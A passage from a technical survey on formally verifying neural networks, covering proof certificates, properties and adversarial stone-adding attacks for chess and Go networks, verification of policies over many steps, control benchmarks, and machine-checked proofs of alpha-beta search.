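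A certificate grows with the number of cases. Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network for property 3 of ACAS Xu. If each final case required 1,000 8-byte multipliers, the certificate would be about 10 MB, which is easy to store and check. The quadrotor proof that took α,β-CROWN 22 hours went through 1.1 billion cases. If half of those were final cases and each needed only 100 multipliers, the certificate would be about 440 GB.

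A verifier could save space by recording only the splits and leaving the checker to recompute the bounds. The checker would then be slower and more complicated, and so harder to trust. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Yizhak Elboher and colleagues propose reducing the work by splitting the proof into two parts. One part verifies a smaller, simplified network, and the other shows that the result carries over to the original.

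VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal. Even a perfect certificate would not solve two of the earlier problems. It proves a statement only about the constraints given to the checker, so it does not show whether the query was correct. If those constraints describe the network in real arithmetic, the certificate also does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

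### Accepting or rejecting a result

Someone who receives a verification result can go through these steps:

1. If the answer is "violated", check that the input lies exactly within X and run it on the deployed system. Accept the answer if the output is forbidden. If it misses only by a rounding error, treat the query as undecided.
2. If the answer is "holds", test how the tool reads the query. Change the property so that a known input violates it, for example by lowering the limit in the small network from 2.5 to 1.9. A tool that still answers "holds" has a bug or has misread the query.
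3. Confirm that the verified file is the one that will run, and write down the precision, hardware and software library. Reject the proof if the verifier's developers exclude that set-up.
4. Ask for the margin. Run the network on many inputs with each implementation that may be used, and measure how far the outputs differ. Then verify a stricter limit that leaves much more room than that.
5. Attack the deployed network directly, starting from the inputs where the verifier's bounds were weakest.
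6. Ask for a certificate and check it with a separate program. If the tool can't produce one, run a second verifier that uses a different method and shares as little code as possible.
7. If the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat, do not rely on margins or on agreement between tools. Accept only a proof that models the deployed arithmetic, or a quantised network whose results do not depend on the order of addition.

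## Policy and value networks at a single position

A policy or value network without search computes one fixed function of the position, so a verification query about it has the same form as one about an aircraft controller. Because the inputs are boards, a program can sometimes check every board in the input set individually. The property is often the harder part of the query to specify, because nobody knows the best move or the true result for most chess and Go positions.

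### Properties of a game network

Let v(x) be the network's value for a position x, from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), and let p_a(x) be its score for move a.

Turning a Go board by 90 degrees doesn't change who is winning, so the value should satisfy

for every x in X, |v(x) − v(Rx)| ≤ ε,

where R is a rotation or reflection. R only rearranges the inputs. The query therefore contains two copies of the network and sets each input of the second equal to an input of the first, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express directly. It needs no outside source of truth, because if the two values differ, at least one must be wrong. A developer can also get this property without a verifier, by averaging the values for all eight orientations of the board. Apart from rounding, the average is the same for every orientation, though it may still be a bad estimate.

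Stones that have no effect on the game should not change the preferred move. Suppose the network prefers move a in position x_0, and B(x_0) contains the positions made by adding such stones. Then the property is

for every x in B(x_0), p_a(x) > p_b(x) for every other move b.

For a single x_0, the formula expresses local robustness to changes in stones rather than pixels, and checking it takes only one copy of the network. If x_0 can be any position in a set, the preferred move at x_0 also varies, so the query needs a second copy to compute it. In both cases, someone has to decide which stones have no effect. The formula is also too strict when two moves are equally good, since switching between them does no harm.

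The other two properties need only one copy each. If a solver has shown that the player to move wins every position in a set W, the value should have the right sign:

for every x in W, v(x) > 0.

And a policy network should never rank a forbidden move a first:

for every x in X, p_b(x) > p_a(x) for some other move b.

An output is in the forbidden set only if it satisfies every inequality, as in property 3 of ACAS Xu. A Go network scores 362 moves (361 board points and a pass), so comparing one move with each of the others gives 361 inequalities. The rules determine which moves are illegal, but only a solver can prove that a legal move loses.

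A network's policy and value outputs should also agree. If the policy gives the highest probability to a move from position x to position y, then v(x) should be close to −v(y), with a minus sign because the opponent moves next. Checking this requires two copies of the network, one for each position, and no ground truth beyond the rules of the game.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested this agreement on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine similar to AlphaZero. Without search, the value changed by more than 0.5 after the recommended move in 3.2% of positions from human games. Searching 400 nodes reduced this to 0.03%. They also tested symmetry, which in chess holds only for positions without pawns or castling rights. Even with 400 nodes of search, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5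 in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions.

A network's policy output can also favour a losing move even when its value output is correct. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a chess position that White can win with c3–c4. Leela's value output correctly favours that move, giving it a 90.3% chance of winning, but its policy output gives 50.4% to a2–a4, which loses. A query about the sign of the value would not detect this mistake.

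Endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play from every chess position with only a few pieces, so they provide ground truth for those positions. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used them to measure the errors of Leela's policy network, with and without search, in three- and four-piece endgames.

### Boxes that contain impossible boards

Suppose two inputs, b and w, describe one point on a Go board. A black stone sets b to 1, a white stone sets w to 1, and both are 0 if the point is empty. If a verification query doesn't specify what is on the point, the usual box constraint lets each input range from 0 to 1 independently. The box contains the three real cases, but it also allows both stones on the same point and fractions of a stone, so a counterexample may not correspond to a real board position.

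Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, describes a network for the game of Nim that contains the expression

max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1).

If a and b are each 0 or 1, the result is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal, so the property "the result is 0 whenever a = b" holds in every real position. But at a = b = 0.5 the result is 1. A complete verifier that works on the box will find such a point and correctly report that the property is violated on the box, even though no real position violates it.

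Adding the constraint b + w ≤ 1 to a Go query rules out two full stones on one point, but still allows half a stone. A mixed-integer solver can require b and w to be whole numbers. Branch and bound can instead split each undecided point into three cases: empty, black and white. Once it has decided every point, the case contains a single board, and running the network on that board settles it without splitting on neurons.

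The board encoding also affects which positions a query covers. IITD Winter Systems School's *Lab Assignment 2* (2023) represents each tic-tac-toe cell by one number, which is 0 for an empty cell and 1 or 2 for a player's mark. If a query allows a cell to be either empty or marked by player 2, the cell's range from 0 to 2 also includes player 1's mark. A counterexample could then be a real board that the query was not meant to cover.

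Some networks, such as Leela, normally receive earlier positions as well as the current board, so a query has to specify the history or allow for every possible one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses a version of Leela that researchers had retrained to take only the current board as input, which would make a query simpler to write.

### When to check every board

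If a query leaves k points of a Go board undecided, there are at most 3^k boards to check. Ten points give 59,049 boards and 20 give about 3.5 billion. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, or about 4,000 network evaluations per second. At that speed, checking every board takes 15 seconds for ten points, ten days for 20 and more than 1,600 years for 30.

Where enumeration is feasible, it has several advantages over a verifier. It never returns an impossible board, and it works for any architecture, including Transformers. It also tests the program that will run, so rounding is not a problem as long as the deployed system adds numbers in the same order.

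A case with ten undecided points contains 59,049 boards, and checking them individually takes one run of the network per board. Interval arithmetic can cover them all with computation equivalent to two runs, so it is worth trying even if it succeeds in only one case in 20,000. On a deep network, however, the interval bounds may be too loose to succeed at all.

CROWN's bounds are tighter, but on a network with millions of ReLUs it could need more than a million backward passes to compute the hidden neurons' ranges. Enumerating the boards takes less computation than this when there are at most about 13 undecided points, which give 1.6 million boards. With more undecided points, CROWN takes less computation, but its result is useless if the bounds are still too loose.

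Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, wrote the weights of Garrido Merchán's ten networks from the rules of each game, without any training. The paper verifies six of them by enumeration, checking them against separate solvers on every reachable position. The largest of these six games, Connect Four on a board of four columns and five rows, has 104,399 positions where the game is not over, and the check took about 100 seconds. The Connect Four network matches perfect play partly because it stores exceptions for 751 positions that its general rules get wrong.

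Two other networks play chess endgames against a lone king. The paper checks them on every legal position with the network to move:

| | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.4 million | 38.9 million |
| Positions | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Plays a legal move | 100% | 100% |
| Gives checkmate when one move is enough | 84.9% | 100% |
| Moves closer to forced checkmate | 7.0% | 39.1% |

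The first result is a proof that neither network ever plays an illegal move on these inputs. The last result shows that this proof guarantees little about the quality of the moves. The full check of the larger network, including 3,000 simulated games, took about six minutes on a 16-core computer without a graphics processor.

Enumeration also catches a fault that sampling could easily miss. These networks subtract a penalty from the score of every illegal move. Garrido Merchán notes that the language models often failed to check that the penalty was large enough. If it is too small, the network can play legally in almost every position but illegally in a few rare ones.

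The solver that provides the ground truth also needs checking. For the rook endgame, its position counts matched an independent computation, and its longest forced win, 16 moves, matched a result from 1970.

### The size of a full Go network

AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 3.6 million ReLUs, about 12,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. They come from one convolutional layer and 19 residual blocks of two layers each, with 92,416 ReLUs per layer. A network with 20 residual blocks would have 3.8 million.

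Verifiers have handled VGG16, which has even more ReLUs, so size alone does not rule out a proof. But adding a stone changes an input from 0 to 1, whereas many image queries change each pixel by only 1/255. The effect also spreads quickly. Each layer combines 3 × 3 neighbouring points, so a stone in the centre can affect 9 points after one layer, 25 after two and the whole board after nine. The stone can affect about 3.1 million of the 3.6 million ReLUs, although many of those may stay on one side of zero.

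Bound propagation is therefore of limited use here. Enumeration is easier when only a few points are undecided, and the bounds are likely to be too loose when many are.

Modern chess networks are also harder to verify because they use attention. The version of Leela in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* is a Transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, more than 1,400 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The best tools still leave many queries on those smaller networks undecided.

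A short search of the literature up to December 2026 found no formal proof about a full-scale chess or Go network, though one may exist. The evidence about such networks comes from tests and attacks.

### Adding stones until the network fails

Lan and colleagues attacked four Go programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. They used 99 games, some played by versions of AlphaGo and others from professional tournaments. The attack works through each game as follows:

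1. Start from the final position and work backwards.
2. List the "meaningless" stones, whose effect on the win rate is at most 0.1 compared with passing. An examiner, KataGo's larger network with 800 simulations, makes this judgement. The stones must also lie inside one player's territory, where people can judge them more easily.
3. Add one meaningless stone, or one of each colour, and run the target network.
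4. Record a failure if the network was right about the original position but its estimated win rate is now wrong by at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate attack looks for a preferred move that reduces the win rate by at least 0.5.

The added stones might mislead the examiner too, so the examiner receives the best move from the original position as a hint. The table shows the share of games in which the attack made each network fail without search.

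| Network | Wrong value, one stone | Wrong value, up to two | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 87% | 96% |

The attack succeeds on a game if it finds one failure anywhere in it, so these figures do not mean that the networks fail in most positions. The attack evaluated an average of about 128,000 positions per game with KataGo's network to look for losing moves.

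Search helped KataGo resist the two-stone attack only once it was fairly deep. On 19 AlphaGo Zero games, the attack made KataGo play a losing move in every game with 25 simulations per move, and in 68% of games with 50. The paper's abstract gives 58% for losing moves at 50 simulations, but the detailed results give that figure for wrong value estimates.

Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. The abstract applies this 90% figure to recognising the inferior moves, but according to the main text, the players recognised all of the losing moves by networks without search and only 70% of those by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

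Some of the failures came from the move history. The networks take recent moves as input as well as the board, so the added stones looked like the latest moves. When the researchers averaged KataGo's policy over two possible histories of the same board, the success rate fell from 84% to 58% for the one-stone attack and from 100% to 89% for the two-stone attack.

The attack takes shortcuts to run quickly, so finding no failure in a game does not prove the game safe. An exhaustive check would be feasible for a single position. Evaluating all 129,960 ways to add one black and one white stone would take about half a minute at AlphaGo Zero's speed, and an examiner with 800 simulations would need about seven hours to evaluate them all. But the examiner is also a network with search and can be wrong, so even a complete check would prove only that the target network never differs from the examiner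 by more than the chosen threshold.

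## Policies over many moves

A policy network can pass a verification query at every position and still fail during a sequence of moves. A proof about the whole sequence therefore has to cover both the network and the rule that turns an action into the next state.

### A controller that always pushes the right way

An invented example with a single number shows how this happens. Let x be how far a pole leans from upright, and call the pole safe while |x| ≤ 2. At each step the lean grows by half, a network adds a push a(x), and the wind adds any w between −0.25 and 0.25:

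x′ = 1.5x + a(x) + w

a(x) = max(0, 1 − x) − max(0, −1 − x) − 1

The network's push is −x while the lean is at most 1, and beyond that it pushes back with its full strength of 1. A verifier can prove that a(x) is negative for every positive x and positive for every negative x, so the network always pushes the pole back towards upright. But suppose the pole starts at x = 1.6 and the wind keeps blowing outwards at 0.25. The lean then goes to 1.65, 1.725, 1.84 and 2.006, and the fourth step is the first to end in an unsafe state.

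A chess policy can also fail without making a bad move. In a won endgame, it may play only moves that keep the win but still shuffle its pieces until the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw.

### Unrolling the network

Bounded model checking searches for a failing run of at most k steps. The verifier writes down k copies of the network and joins them with the transition rule T:

s_0 in X_0

s_{t+1} = T(s_t, f(s_t), w_t) for t = 0, …, k − 1

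some s_t is unsafe

If T is piecewise linear, this is an ordinary query for an SMT or mixed-integer solver. For a pole that starts at 1.6, the query has no solution at k = 3, but at k = 4 the solver returns a counterexample with four gusts of 0.25. If an exact solver finds no solution, the policy is safe for k steps but may still fail at step k + 1.

Ten copies of an ACAS Xu network, one for each step, would contain 3,000 ReLUs, and the later copies are harder to verify because their inputs range more widely. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) measured how verification time grows with the number of steps, using a simulated lunar lander in uncertain wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, which give it memory by feeding part of their output back in at the next step. They checked whether the lander's tilt stays below a limit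 after t steps. With the strictest tilt limit, an older method took 23 seconds for one step and 8,649 seconds for five, and exceeded the 10,000-second timeout at six.

Hosseini and colleagues first bound every neuron at every step, then use those bounds to fix as many ReLUs as possible before calling the mixed-integer solver. Their new method took 50 seconds for five steps and 396 seconds for ten. They claim a speedup of around an order of magnitude over the best earlier encoding, but their timings at ten steps show a factor of about four.

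### Induction and invariants

A verifier can use k-induction to prove that a policy is safe over runs of any length. In the base query, it checks whether a run from X_0 can leave the safe set within k steps. In the step query, it checks whether any k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, can lead to an unsafe one. If neither can happen, every run from X_0 stays safe.

For the pole, k-induction fails for every k, even if the pole always starts upright. When the lean is slightly above 1.5 and the wind blows outwards, the excess over 1.5 grows by only half at each step. A run that starts close enough to 1.5 therefore stays safe for k steps and then becomes unsafe. The pole can never reach these starting states from upright, but the step query covers all safe states, including unreachable ones.

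An inductive invariant gets round this. It is a set I of states that satisfies three conditions:

- X_0 lies inside I.
- For every s in I and every allowed w, T(s, f(s), w) is also in I.
- I contains no unsafe state.

For a pole that starts upright, I = [−1, 1] works. On this range 1 − x lies between 0 and 2, and −1 − x lies between −2 and 0, so neither ReLU is unstable and a(x) is exactly −x. The next lean is 0.5x + w, which lies between −0.75 and 0.75, inside I. This proves safety for all time with one copy of the network and no splitting.

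Finding I is the hard part. Hosseini and colleagues use two automatic searches, and neither would find this one. The first search starts from X_0 and keeps adding the states that can come next until nothing new appears. If the pole starts exactly upright, its largest possible lean is 0.25 after one step, then 0.375, then 0.4375. The lean approaches 0.5 but never reaches it, so the search never ends. It would end after one step if X_0 were [−0.5, 0.5], so a stronger property can be easier to prove. The second search starts from all possible states and applies the transition rule repeatedly until the result fits inside the safe set. That never happens here, because a pole that leans far enough keeps falling.

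### Sets of reachable states

At each step t, reachability tools take a set R_t that contains every possible state and compute a set R_{t+1} that contains every possible next state. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe up to the last step computed.

The error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a tool bounds the pole with plain intervals. It treats 1.5x and a(x) as independent, although a(x) is −x and cancels most of 1.5x. Each step then turns a range of half-width r into one of half-width 2.5r + 0.25. Starting from upright, the bounds after the first three steps are 0.25, 0.875 and 2.44. After the third step, the tool can no longer rule out a fall, although the true maximum is 0.4375. Linear bounds keep the relation between x and a(x) and give the exact range.

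With more than one state variable, the shape used to enclose the set matters too. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees and the tool encloses the result in an upright box, the box is about 1.4 times as wide as the square. After ten such steps, the box is 32 times as wide, even if the policy is correct. Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes avoid much of this growth because they can rotate with the set. Marzari and colleagues note that the error still grows with the length of the run, and that tools have to split the starting set to limit it.

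### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A certificate is a function of the state that proves something about every run through inequalities on one step. A barrier function B describes an invariant as the set where B(s) ≤ 0. The verifier must prove

B(s) ≤ 0 for every s in X_0,

B(s) > 0 for every unsafe s,

B(T(s, f(s), w)) ≤ 0 whenever B(s) ≤ 0, for every allowed w.

For the pole, B(x) = |x| − 1 gives the invariant [−1, 1] again.

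A Lyapunov function V proves that the state approaches a target s*:

V(s*) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other s in the region,

V(T(s, f(s))) < V(s) for every s in the region except s*.

Runs must also be unable to leave the region. Without wind, V(x) = |x| satisfies the inequalities wherever |x| < 2. With wind, the pole can't settle exactly at 0, so the second inequality has to be weaker. When the lean is between 0.6 and 1.4, V falls by at least 0.05 per step whatever the wind does, so a pole that starts at 1.4 comes within 0.6 of upright in at most 16 steps.

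In a chess endgame, the number of moves to forced checkmate could serve as V. It would have to fall after each of the policy's moves, whatever legal reply the opponent makes. Garrido Merchán's network for king-and-rook endgames chooses a move that brings mate closer in only 7% of positions, so this certificate fails for it in the other 93%.

For most systems, nobody can write V by hand, so researchers train a second network to represent it. The query then contains the policy, the transition rule and two copies of V, one for each side of the inequality. Marzari and colleagues point out that such methods shift the verification burden without removing it. The neural-controller benchmarks described earlier check stability conditions of this kind. These conditions are hard to prove near the target, where the decrease in V shrinks towards zero.

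### Predicate abstraction for planning problems

Planning problems have discrete actions, such as "load the package" or "drive left", and often no useful notion of distance. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), Marcel Vinzent, Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann introduced a method for verifying policies on these problems. The method groups states by the answers to a few yes/no questions, called predicates. The original version takes the predicates as given and consists of steps 1 to 4 below. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), Vinzent, Siddhant Sharma and Hoffmann added step 5, which finds new predicates automatically.

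1. Treat each combination of answers as one abstract state.
2. For each pair of abstract states A and B and each action, ask whether some real state in A makes the policy choose that action and can lead to a state in B. The SMT solver Marabou answers this, because the question contains the network.
3. Draw an arrow from A to B if the answer is yes.
4. If no path of arrows leads from a start state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for runs of any length.
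5. If there is such a path, check whether a real run follows it. If none does, add predicates that break the path, and repeat.

In the pole example, the single predicate "|x| ≤ 2" isn't enough to prove safety. The safe group has an arrow to the unsafe group because a pole at 1.9 can fall, although no run that starts upright makes that transition. Adding the predicate "|x| ≤ 1" puts the inner states, including upright, in their own group. No arrow leaves that group, which completes the proof.

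Each question involves only one decision of the policy, so building the abstraction never requires unrolling the network. But p predicates allow up to 2^p abstract states, and the method works only if a manageable set of predicates captures why the policy is safe.

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues apply the method to policies made of decision trees. A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, and an ensemble adds up the leaf values of many trees. They replace Marabou with Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only a range for each input, so they turn every other condition into extra trees that subtract a large penalty when an input violates it. The same technique handles policies that choose only among the legal actions, as game programs do.

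The experiments covered four domains:

- In Blocksworld, the policy stacks blocks.
- In Transport, a truck delivers packages.
- Beluga comes from a logistics problem at Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive in one order and the factory requests them in another, which the policy can't predict. A state is unsafe if every storage rack is full.
- In Turtlebot, a robot steers by distance sensors. Earlier work had checked only that the robot does not drive into a wall directly in front of it, and Jain and colleagues extended this to a wall k steps away.

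They left out the sliding-tile 8-puzzle because no policy for it, neural or tree-based, played well enough to be worth verifying.

Each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The tree ensembles had learned by imitating neural policies and performed about as well, but were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. Veritas was at least ten times as fast as two general solvers, Z3 and Gurobi, except on the smallest Blocksworld problems, where Gurobi was about as fast. Results against nuXmv, a standard model checker, were mixed, with each approach solving problems that the other could not. However, nuXmv's own version of predicate abstraction, which is not built for learned policies, solved none.

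### VIPER and its successors

Verifying a decision tree in place of a network is an older idea. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER runs the current tree, records the action the trained network would choose in each state the tree visits, and trains a new tree on those actions. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward.

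One verified policy is a decision tree that plays a toy version of Pong, in which a single paddle keeps a ball in play. The tree's inputs are numbers for the positions and the ball's velocity rather than pixels, so the game is piecewise linear and an SMT solver can check it. The proof is a form of induction. It shows that from every state in a starting region, the ball returns to that region within a fixed number of steps, so the tree never loses a game that starts there.

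Such a proof covers only the tree, so the tree has to replace the network in use. Later work tried to preserve more of what the network had learned. In *MoËT* (2019), Marko Vasić and colleagues combined several trees, using a learned rule that sets each tree's weight. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), He Zhu and colleagues kept the network in use. They searched for a simple program that imitates the network, proved an invariant for the program, and had the program take over whenever the network was about to violate the invariant.

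Pong needs only a handful of numbers. Nobody has shown that a small tree can play Go nearly as well as a network does.

### What no algorithm can decide

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a neural agent always eventually reaches a given set of states. They show how to simulate any computer program with an agent and its environment. The digits of two real numbers store the program's memory, and a piecewise-linear transition rule shifts and changes those digits. The agent reaches the target states exactly when the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. The result holds even with no opponent and a deterministic environment that has a single starting state.

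The undecidability result requires numbers of unlimited precision. A board game has finitely many positions, so the same question about a chess policy is decidable in principle, though chess has far too many positions to list.

The question becomes decidable, even for real-valued states, when the number of steps is limited. Akintunde and colleagues study a bounded form of CTL, a logic for systems whose future can branch. Its formulas combine "on every path, after k steps" with "on some path, after k steps". They prove that checking these formulas is PSpace-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is also in coNExpTime, so whenever a formula is false, there is evidence of the violation that a program can check in exponential time.

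Safety for k steps is an easier special case because stating it requires only the quantifier "on every path". A single bad run refutes it, so checking it is coNP-complete, about as hard as an ordinary query about one run of a network.

### Temporal logic for agents with memory

Hosseini and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which describes a single run with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They handle policies with memory by making the memory part of the state, so an invariant has to restrict the memory too. If a chess network reads earlier positions, those positions would likewise have to be part of the state and restricted by the invariant.

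For properties without a time limit, some verification methods combine unrolling and invariants with a search for a lasso. A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory, without having reached the target. The run can repeat this loop forever, which disproves the claim that it eventually reaches the target. The search needs an exact solver because loose bounds can suggest loops that don't exist.

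Their main result for runs of unlimited length concerns a pole balanced on a cart. The pole must always stay within a given angle, and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. A policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons satisfied this property for all four angles tested, and each proof took at most 12 seconds. The solver quickly found failures for a policy with one layer of 16. A policy with one layer of 32 was harder to check than either, and two of its four queries timed out.

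The equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which the researchers replaced with piecewise-linear approximations, so "always" refers to the approximate model. The proof applies to the original equations only if it also accounts for the approximation error.

In a second experiment, two or four agents moved towards landmarks, and each temporal operator in the properties covered at most nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. According to the paper, the first agent satisfies "eventually reach a landmark and stay there" but fails "always reach a landmark again". As the paper defines them, the first property implies the second, so at least one verdict or label must be wrong.

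### Twelve control benchmarks

The yearly ARCH-COMP comparison tests tools on controllers whose surroundings change continuously over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, from four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows seven of the tasks, with times in seconds for completed proofs. The fourth tool, immrax, attempted only five benchmarks.

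| Task | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | 5 × 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle: reach a goal within 10 s | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Quadrotor: settle at a set height | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Robot navigation, trained on sets of states | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
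| Cart and pole: come to rest after 8 s | not stated | smaller start set only | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking: respect a speed limit | 2 × 256 | unknown | no result | unknown |

Together, the tools settled nine of the 12 benchmarks as stated, each with a proof or a failing run. None of them solved the docking task. Its network and dynamics are fairly simple, but the speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable while its computed set grew out of control. JuliaReach completed a proof after halving the range of starting speeds in each direction. For the cart and pole, CORA shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, leaving about 2.6% of its volume.

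The two navigation controllers are the same size and differ only in training. CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states about 180 times as fast as the other, so training for verification also helps in closed loops.

A proof can also depend on how time is modeled. In the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. immrax instead assumes the controller reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a failure in a pendulum task that the other three tools had proved safe.

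All the networks have at most five hidden layers and about a thousand neurons, far fewer than in the image classifiers that verifiers can handle for a single decision. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

### The opponent's free choice

These models represent an opponent the same way they represent wind, with a transition rule that allows several next states. A safety proof has to cover all of them. In a board game, one step consists of the policy's move followed by any legal reply. Because the policy is fixed, only the opponent has a choice, so "the policy never reaches a lost position within k moves" is one of the easier, coNP-complete properties.

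Akintunde and colleagues tested this on VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Its nine networks have 100 ReLUs each. In their model, the pilot chooses one of three accelerations at each step. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet.

Two ways of handling the choice were tested. One puts all the branches into a single mixed-integer program, whose size grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The other solves a separate, smaller program for each of the 3^k sequences of choices over k steps. For an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the separate programs proved safety at the sixth step in 797 seconds, after checking 729 sequences on eight parallel processes. The single program exceeded its two-hour limit from the fourth step on. A game with 30 legal replies per move would have 729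 million sequences over six moves.

For a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the solver found a run in which the distance falls to 97.7 feet at the third step. This violates the property, but it is not a near-collision because the aircraft are still 22 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

The same scenario, with ten steps, is one of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. Its specification requires safety for every choice by the pilot, but the three tools run on it could not handle free choices efficiently and fixed one acceleration per step. With the middle value, all three proved the 22.5 case safe, a correct result that covers only a pilot who always chooses that value. With the "worst" value, the one that brings the aircraft closer together, CORA and CROWN-Reach both found a violation.

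Choosing the worst acceleration at each step does not necessarily produce the worst outcome over ten steps, because each acceleration also affects the advice that follows. Similarly, a chess opponent who always makes the most threatening move is not necessarily the most dangerous one.

A proof could avoid listing sequences of replies by using an invariant, which is a set of positions that contains no lost position and that the game never leaves, whatever the opponent plays. For a pole, the interval [−1, 1] is enough. No comparably short description is known for a useful set of chess or Go positions, so proving something about such positions usually requires searching the replies.

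## Proving tree search correct and proving positions by search

A proof that relies on searching an opponent's replies depends on the search program being correct. Game programs use shortcuts to search quickly, and small mistakes in these shortcuts are hard to find by testing, so researchers have proved some search algorithms correct. When a search runs all the way to the end of the game, its result is a proof about the starting position.

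### Minimax and the alpha-beta window

Minimax works backwards from the leaves of a game tree, the positions where the search stops. Each leaf has a score, and a high score is good for White:

value(s) = score(s), if s is a leaf

value(s) = the largest value among the next positions, if White is to move

value(s) = the smallest value among the next positions, if Black is to move

Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that can't change the answer. Suppose White can play A or B. Black's replies to A lead to scores of 3 and 5, so A is worth 3. If Black's first reply to B leads to a score of 2, B is worth at most 2, and the search can ignore Black's other replies to B.

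To do this, the search carries a window (α, β). White can already get at least α elsewhere in the tree, and Black can already hold White to β. The search needs the exact value of a position only if it lies between the two. If e is the true value and x is the value the search returns, then x is correct when

x ≤ α and e ≤ x (x is an upper bound), or

α < x < β and e = x (x is exact), or

x ≥ β and e ≥ x (x is a lower bound).

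In the example, α is 3 when the search reaches B, and the search returns 2 for B. If one of the skipped replies leads to −7, the true value of B is −7, but 2 is still a correct return value because it is an upper bound on the true value. At the start of the search the window contains every possible score, so the final result is exact.

Nipkow (2024), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified*, proved several versions of alpha-beta correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore's 1975 analysis used a weaker condition, requiring only that x and e lie on the same side of the window. That condition would allow a return value of −20 for B, which is harmless at the root but wrong as an upper bound. A program that stores bounds for later use needs the stronger condition, and Nipkow showed that both common versions, fail-hard and fail-soft, satisfy it.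 He also proved that they search the same part of the tree and that fail-soft's answer is at least as close to the true value as fail-hard's.

The work also exposed a flaw in a version of alpha-beta that John Hughes had derived from the definition of minimax in a much-cited paper. Hughes's version looked simpler than the standard algorithm, and Nipkow suspected that it pruned too little. Hughes confirmed this by comparing the two on random trees. His version still returns the right value, so proving its result correct would not have revealed the problem.

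### Cached results from other depths

Different move orders often lead to the same position. Game programs avoid searching it again by keeping a transposition table, a cache of earlier results. Each entry has a value, the depth of the search that produced it, and a flag that marks the value as exact, a lower bound or an upper bound.

Without a transposition table, a search to depth d should return the minimax value of the tree cut off at depth d. With one, a search to depth 2 can use a stored result from a depth-4 search of the same position. The value of the parent position may then combine a depth-4 result for one move with a depth-2 result for another, so it need not equal the value of the tree cut off at any single depth.

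Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, replace the fixed tree with a "witness". A result is correct if there is some tree that justifies it, and that tree must meet these conditions:

- It is part of the full game tree and contains every position down to depth d.
- Below depth d, it includes either all the moves from a position or none of them.
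- The returned value is a correct alpha-beta result for this tree.

The all-or-none condition matters because a tree that left out selected replies could justify many wrong values. Every entry in the table also needs a witness. The proof allows the table's contents to change at any time as long as the entries stay valid, so it covers programs that overwrite old entries when the table is full.

The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove Wikipedia's version of the algorithm correct. The proof is about 850 lines long, and Dafny checks it in about four seconds. They believe it is the first such proof for a depth-limited search with a table. An earlier Isabelle proof by Nipkow and colleagues included a table, but the search had no depth limit, so entries from different depths could not mix.

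### The counterexample to Marsland's variant

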